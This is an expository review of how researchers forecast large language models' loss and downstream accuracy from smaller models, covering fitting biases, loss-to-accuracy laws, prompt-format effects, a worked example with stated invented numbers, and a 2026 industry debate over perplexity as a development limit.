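Forecasting a large model's performance from small ones takes much less compute than training many large models. Suppose a developer has trained models with up to 10²⁰ operations and wants to know how well one trained with 10²⁴ would answer questions from a new source. The developer has to use compute to predict loss on familiar text, use that to predict loss on the new text, and then predict accuracy from the loss on the new text. Researchers have forecast loss on familiar text very accurately. Forecasts of accuracy on a particular test are much less reliable, even without a deliberate shift.

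### From compute to loss

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has one of the best results. It registered a forecast of the final loss for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of a smaller model in the series.

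Some forecasts will do worse than this because the fitting methods have faults. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the parabolas that the equal-compute method uses to find the best model size. The true curve is only approximately a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, it rises faster on one side, so the fitted parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place.

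To isolate this fault, Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from the original Chinchilla equation for models from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times that size. The method recovered the right exponent, but its recommended token counts were about 5% too low at every budget. With more unequal exponents (α = 0.46 and β = 0.15), they were 23% too low. Sampling only from half to twice the best size cut the error for the Chinchilla equation to 0.3%.

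The error was larger on real data. Czech and colleagues applied the method to the runs that Meta published for Llama 3, and its estimate of the best number of training tokens was about 60% higher than that from a direct fit of the whole equation. Using that estimate at the budget of the 405-billion-parameter model would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Llama 3's exponents are nearly equal, so asymmetry explains little of the error. Most of the error came from budgets where the runs were not centred on the best size or where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum.

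This bias matters more for planning a run than for forecasting its loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla equation, wasting 6.5% of the compute raises the part of the loss above the floor by only about 1%.

#### Different constants that fit equally well

Fitting the whole equation directly avoids the parabola, but *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) showed that very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. The standard procedure starts a search from many initial guesses and returns only the best result, so the researcher never sees the alternatives.

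On one synthetic dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. On four real sets of runs, including Delphi's, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure didn't find the best fit, and its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

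Even disagreements this large about compute amount to small disagreements about loss, because the curve is so flat at large scale. Near Chinchilla's budget, the refitted equation implies that 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats, and 146 times as much by about 0.09. These reductions are 3% to 5% of the total loss. Delphi's forecast came within 0.2%, which is far more accurate than this spread would suggest, but one success doesn't show how often a single fit will be right.

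Outsiders often can't check how a scaling law was fitted. In their survey of 51 scaling papers, Li and colleagues found that 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided analysis code. Of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Researchers have not agreed on how far beyond the fitted range a law remains accurate.

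### From familiar text to new text

The loss-to-loss law converts a predicted loss on the training source into a predicted loss on other text. A developer can also skip the conversion and fit an ordinary scaling law to small models' losses on the new text. Gadre and colleagues tried this with models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages. Their loss predictions were often far off for computer code but reliable for German.

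So how different new text looks from the training data is not a safe guide to whether a scaling law can forecast the loss on it. Loss on German text followed a smooth trend, even though German should be rare in a corpus filtered for English. The filters may have removed most code-like text, as Magnusson and colleagues suspected had happened with scientific markup, but Gadre and colleagues did not test that explanation.

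Both methods assume that the trend among small models continues in larger ones. It did not on the Prompt Injection task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and choosing better constants can't prevent that kind of error.

### From loss to accuracy

Gadre and colleagues proposed an equation that connects a model's loss L to its error rate on downstream tasks:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

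Here ε is the error rate that very weak models approach, and k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error rate drops. In terms of perplexity, the error rate is ε − k × perplexity^−γ.

They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. To forecast the largest models' error rates, they predicted loss from compute and the number of tokens per parameter, then put that loss into the equation above. The runs used for the forecast took a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gap between that model's predicted and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate.

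| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

The averages are excellent even though the individual forecasts are poor, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The HellaSwag forecast stands out because Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted *loss* on that benchmark to within 1.6%. The two studies used different models and predictors, but the contrast suggests that accuracy is harder to forecast than loss.

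Even for the average, an accurate forecast depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also limited the average to tasks on which a model with about 154 million parameters could score at least 10 points above chance. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it excludes tasks that small models can't yet do.

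#### One task at a time

Lourie and colleagues used the same results to examine each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Only 18 tasks (39%) closely followed a linear law, meaning a straight line after a transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. On the other 28, performance was noisy, had no trend, rose and fell, jumped suddenly or got worse with scale.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. An average over tasks that small models can already do may be predictable even if most individual tasks are not. For someone worried about a particular shift, the results for individual tasks are more relevant, because an average over 17 tests can easily hide a failure on one.

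The forecast also depends on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues plotted HellaSwag accuracy against loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama fell on one curve. When they plotted the same accuracies against loss on 100 programming languages, the curves separated. The C4 models appeared much more accurate at a given loss because they were worse at predicting code, which hardly matters for HellaSwag's everyday passages. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training corpus appeared better.

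#### Prompt formats

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies' results on ten shared tasks and found different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in the other study, which gave models more answer options. BoolQ scores showed no visible trend in the other study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

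Held and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt directly by comparing three ways of asking the same MMLU questions. They calculated R², the share of the variation in loss that scale explains.

| Format | What researchers score | R² | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The letter of the answer, with all options shown | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Continuation | The text of the answer, with no options shown | 0.68 | 57.7% |
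| Modified multiple choice | The letter and text together, with all options shown | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The modified format makes loss about twice as predictable as it is with ordinary multiple choice and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Held and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices cause much of the disagreement between the two papers. They also report reliable scaling on various other tasks.

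This is good evidence that some scaling curves look erratic because of how performance is measured. But an R² of 0.61 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. And if larger models follow a misleading cue more often, the reversal is real, and a better format will make it easier to see rather than remove it.

#### Tasks that small models can't do

When small models score near zero, their scores provide no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives an example from the Delphi models. A standard law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations underestimated the accuracy of a 10²³-operation model on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 13 points. The model scored 25.9%. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations still left the forecast 12 points too low. By contrast, Marin's forecast of the loss at 10²³ operations was nearly perfect.

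The paper's solution is to give models hints based on information they would not normally see. Varying the amount of help turns one test into a range of easier versions, so even small models get some questions right. A law fitted to these results forecast performance to within 3 points.

Hints might be less useful after a concept shift. If a model fails because it follows a familiar cue, a hint towards the right answer could remove the failure the test is meant to measure.

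Another approach is to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens rather than only their average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to do this, and argues that averaging hides useful signals and that no single formula fits every task. This could help when a model improves on common words but not on the rarer ones that a task needs. But the network learns from past examples, so its predictions could also be wrong when a new kind of failure appears.

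### How a small error grows

This example shows how these uncertainties combine. The training losses come from the refitted Chinchilla equation, and the other numbers are invented. The equation predicts a loss 0.74 nats above the floor for the best model trained with 10²⁰ operations, and 0.14 nats above it for the best model trained with 10²⁴.

The developer tests three small models on four-option questions from a new source and measures the loss on the correct answers. The losses are about 3.78, 2.71 and 2.00 nats. The developer then fits the loss-to-loss law, whose exponent κ describes how fast the new loss approaches its floor compared with the training loss. To convert loss to accuracy, suppose that

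$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L - 0.85)}}$$

so that a model with a high loss scores 25%, the same as guessing. In the table below, each value of κ comes with the floor and the multiplier K that best match the small models.

| κ | Floor | Fitted loss at 10¹⁸ | At 10¹⁹ | At 10²⁰ | Predicted loss at 10²⁴ | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 3.78 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 81% |
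| 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 59% |
| 1.10 | 0.79 | 3.78 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 40% |

For the small models, the three fits differ only at 10¹⁹ operations, by about 0.02 nats each, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. But changing κ by 0.1 moves the predicted accuracy by about 20 points, and the predictions range from a fairly good score to a poor one.

An error in the first step as small as Delphi's, about 0.2% of the training loss, would change the middle forecast by only one to two points. An error of 0.06 nats, like the smaller of the two differences implied by Mlodozeniec and Frei's results, would change it by about 20 points.

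The accuracy curve is also uncertain, because all three small models score at chance and their scores don't indicate where accuracy begins to rise. If the midpoint of the curve were at a loss of 0.95 instead of 0.85, the middle forecast would be 77% instead of 59%. Held and colleagues address this by using a larger model to help estimate the curve and checking it on public models. This works only if the new model has about the same accuracy at a given loss as existing models.

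The example is sensitive partly because the large model falls on the steep part of the curve. If the model were well above or below that part, the same error in loss would hardly matter. But developers most want a forecast when they don't know whether a model can do a task, and in those cases the model is often on the steep part.

### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated how much one can infer about a model's abilities from a single loss figure. They were discussing how to slow AI development if safety required it. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

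In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one such metric and quoted a commenter from METR, which evaluates AI systems, who considered it much better than compute alone. Developers keep getting more from the same compute, so a limit on compute would miss some of their progress, which loss would reflect, at least for improvements in pretraining.

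Anthropic's reply came from Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now the company's chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, though. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards models for good answers and actions, so a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of that stage. They could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

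*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A curve that predicts accuracy from loss therefore applies only to models with similar post-training. If a developer fits the curve to one generation of models and then changes the post-training, the accuracy forecast for the next generation could be badly wrong even if the loss forecast is perfect.

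Given the finding that open models keep improving at a fixed perplexity, Ivanov concluded that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the same holds for the leading closed models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap made post-training the main way to improve models.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about distribution shift. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Predicting performance on medical questions, for example, from loss on OpenAI's internal source code would require a loss-to-loss law that nobody outside the company can fit. A shared public test set would make the numbers comparable, but developers could then choose training text that resembles it.

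So the two companies disagree more about policy than about forecasting. Kaplan accepts that loss predicts the strength of a pretrained model, the claim that scaling laws support best. Loss is a much weaker measure of what a finished model can do, and an even weaker predictor of what it will do when a familiar cue is misleading.

### Forecasts registered in advance

Most studies of forecasting test their methods on large models that already exist, so researchers can adjust the equation, the range of models or the choice of tasks after seeing those models' results, even without meaning to. Wu and Lo's choice of take-off point is an example.

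The fairest test would be to publish a forecast for named shifted test sets before training the large model. Some researchers have already published forecasts in advance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) printed its fitted equations, including one for unscrambling words, so that others could check them against future models. Marin registered its forecast of Delphi's loss and uses the same process to forecast results on MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and GSM8K. But these are ordinary tests, not ones designed so that a familiar cue points to the wrong answer.

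A useful set of tests would include both kinds of shift. Nigerian English and scientific papers full of markup would test whether a forecast stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Newly written questions with negations, redefined symbols or misleading examples would test whether it stays accurate when the correct answer changes. The second group should include tasks on which small models are improving and tasks on which they are getting worse. Otherwise, a method that always extends the trend could look good by luck.

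The forecasters would have to fix the prompt format, the scoring rule and the text used to measure loss, since each can change the trend. They should also give a range that covers every fit matching the small models about equally well. In the worked example, that range would be 40% to 81%, which might be too wide to be useful but would at least warn the developer. A successful forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that the large model will score the same as the best small one.

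Registering a separate forecast for each step would help show where a prediction failed. If the training loss matched its forecast but the loss on the new text did not, the error would be in the loss-to-loss law. If both losses matched but the accuracy did not, the error would be in the conversion from loss to accuracy. Testing the model before and after post-training would show whether a forecast that worked for the base model still held for the finished one.

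Testing a forecast requires more than one large model, because a single forecast can succeed or fail by chance. Researchers could practise on Delphi, since Marin has released both the small and large models, with several training runs at some of the larger sizes. They could fit their laws to the small models, publish the forecasts, and only then run the shifted tests on the large ones. A developer about to train a much larger model could do the same with little extra compute, because the small models usually exist already and would only need to be tested on a few thousand more questions.
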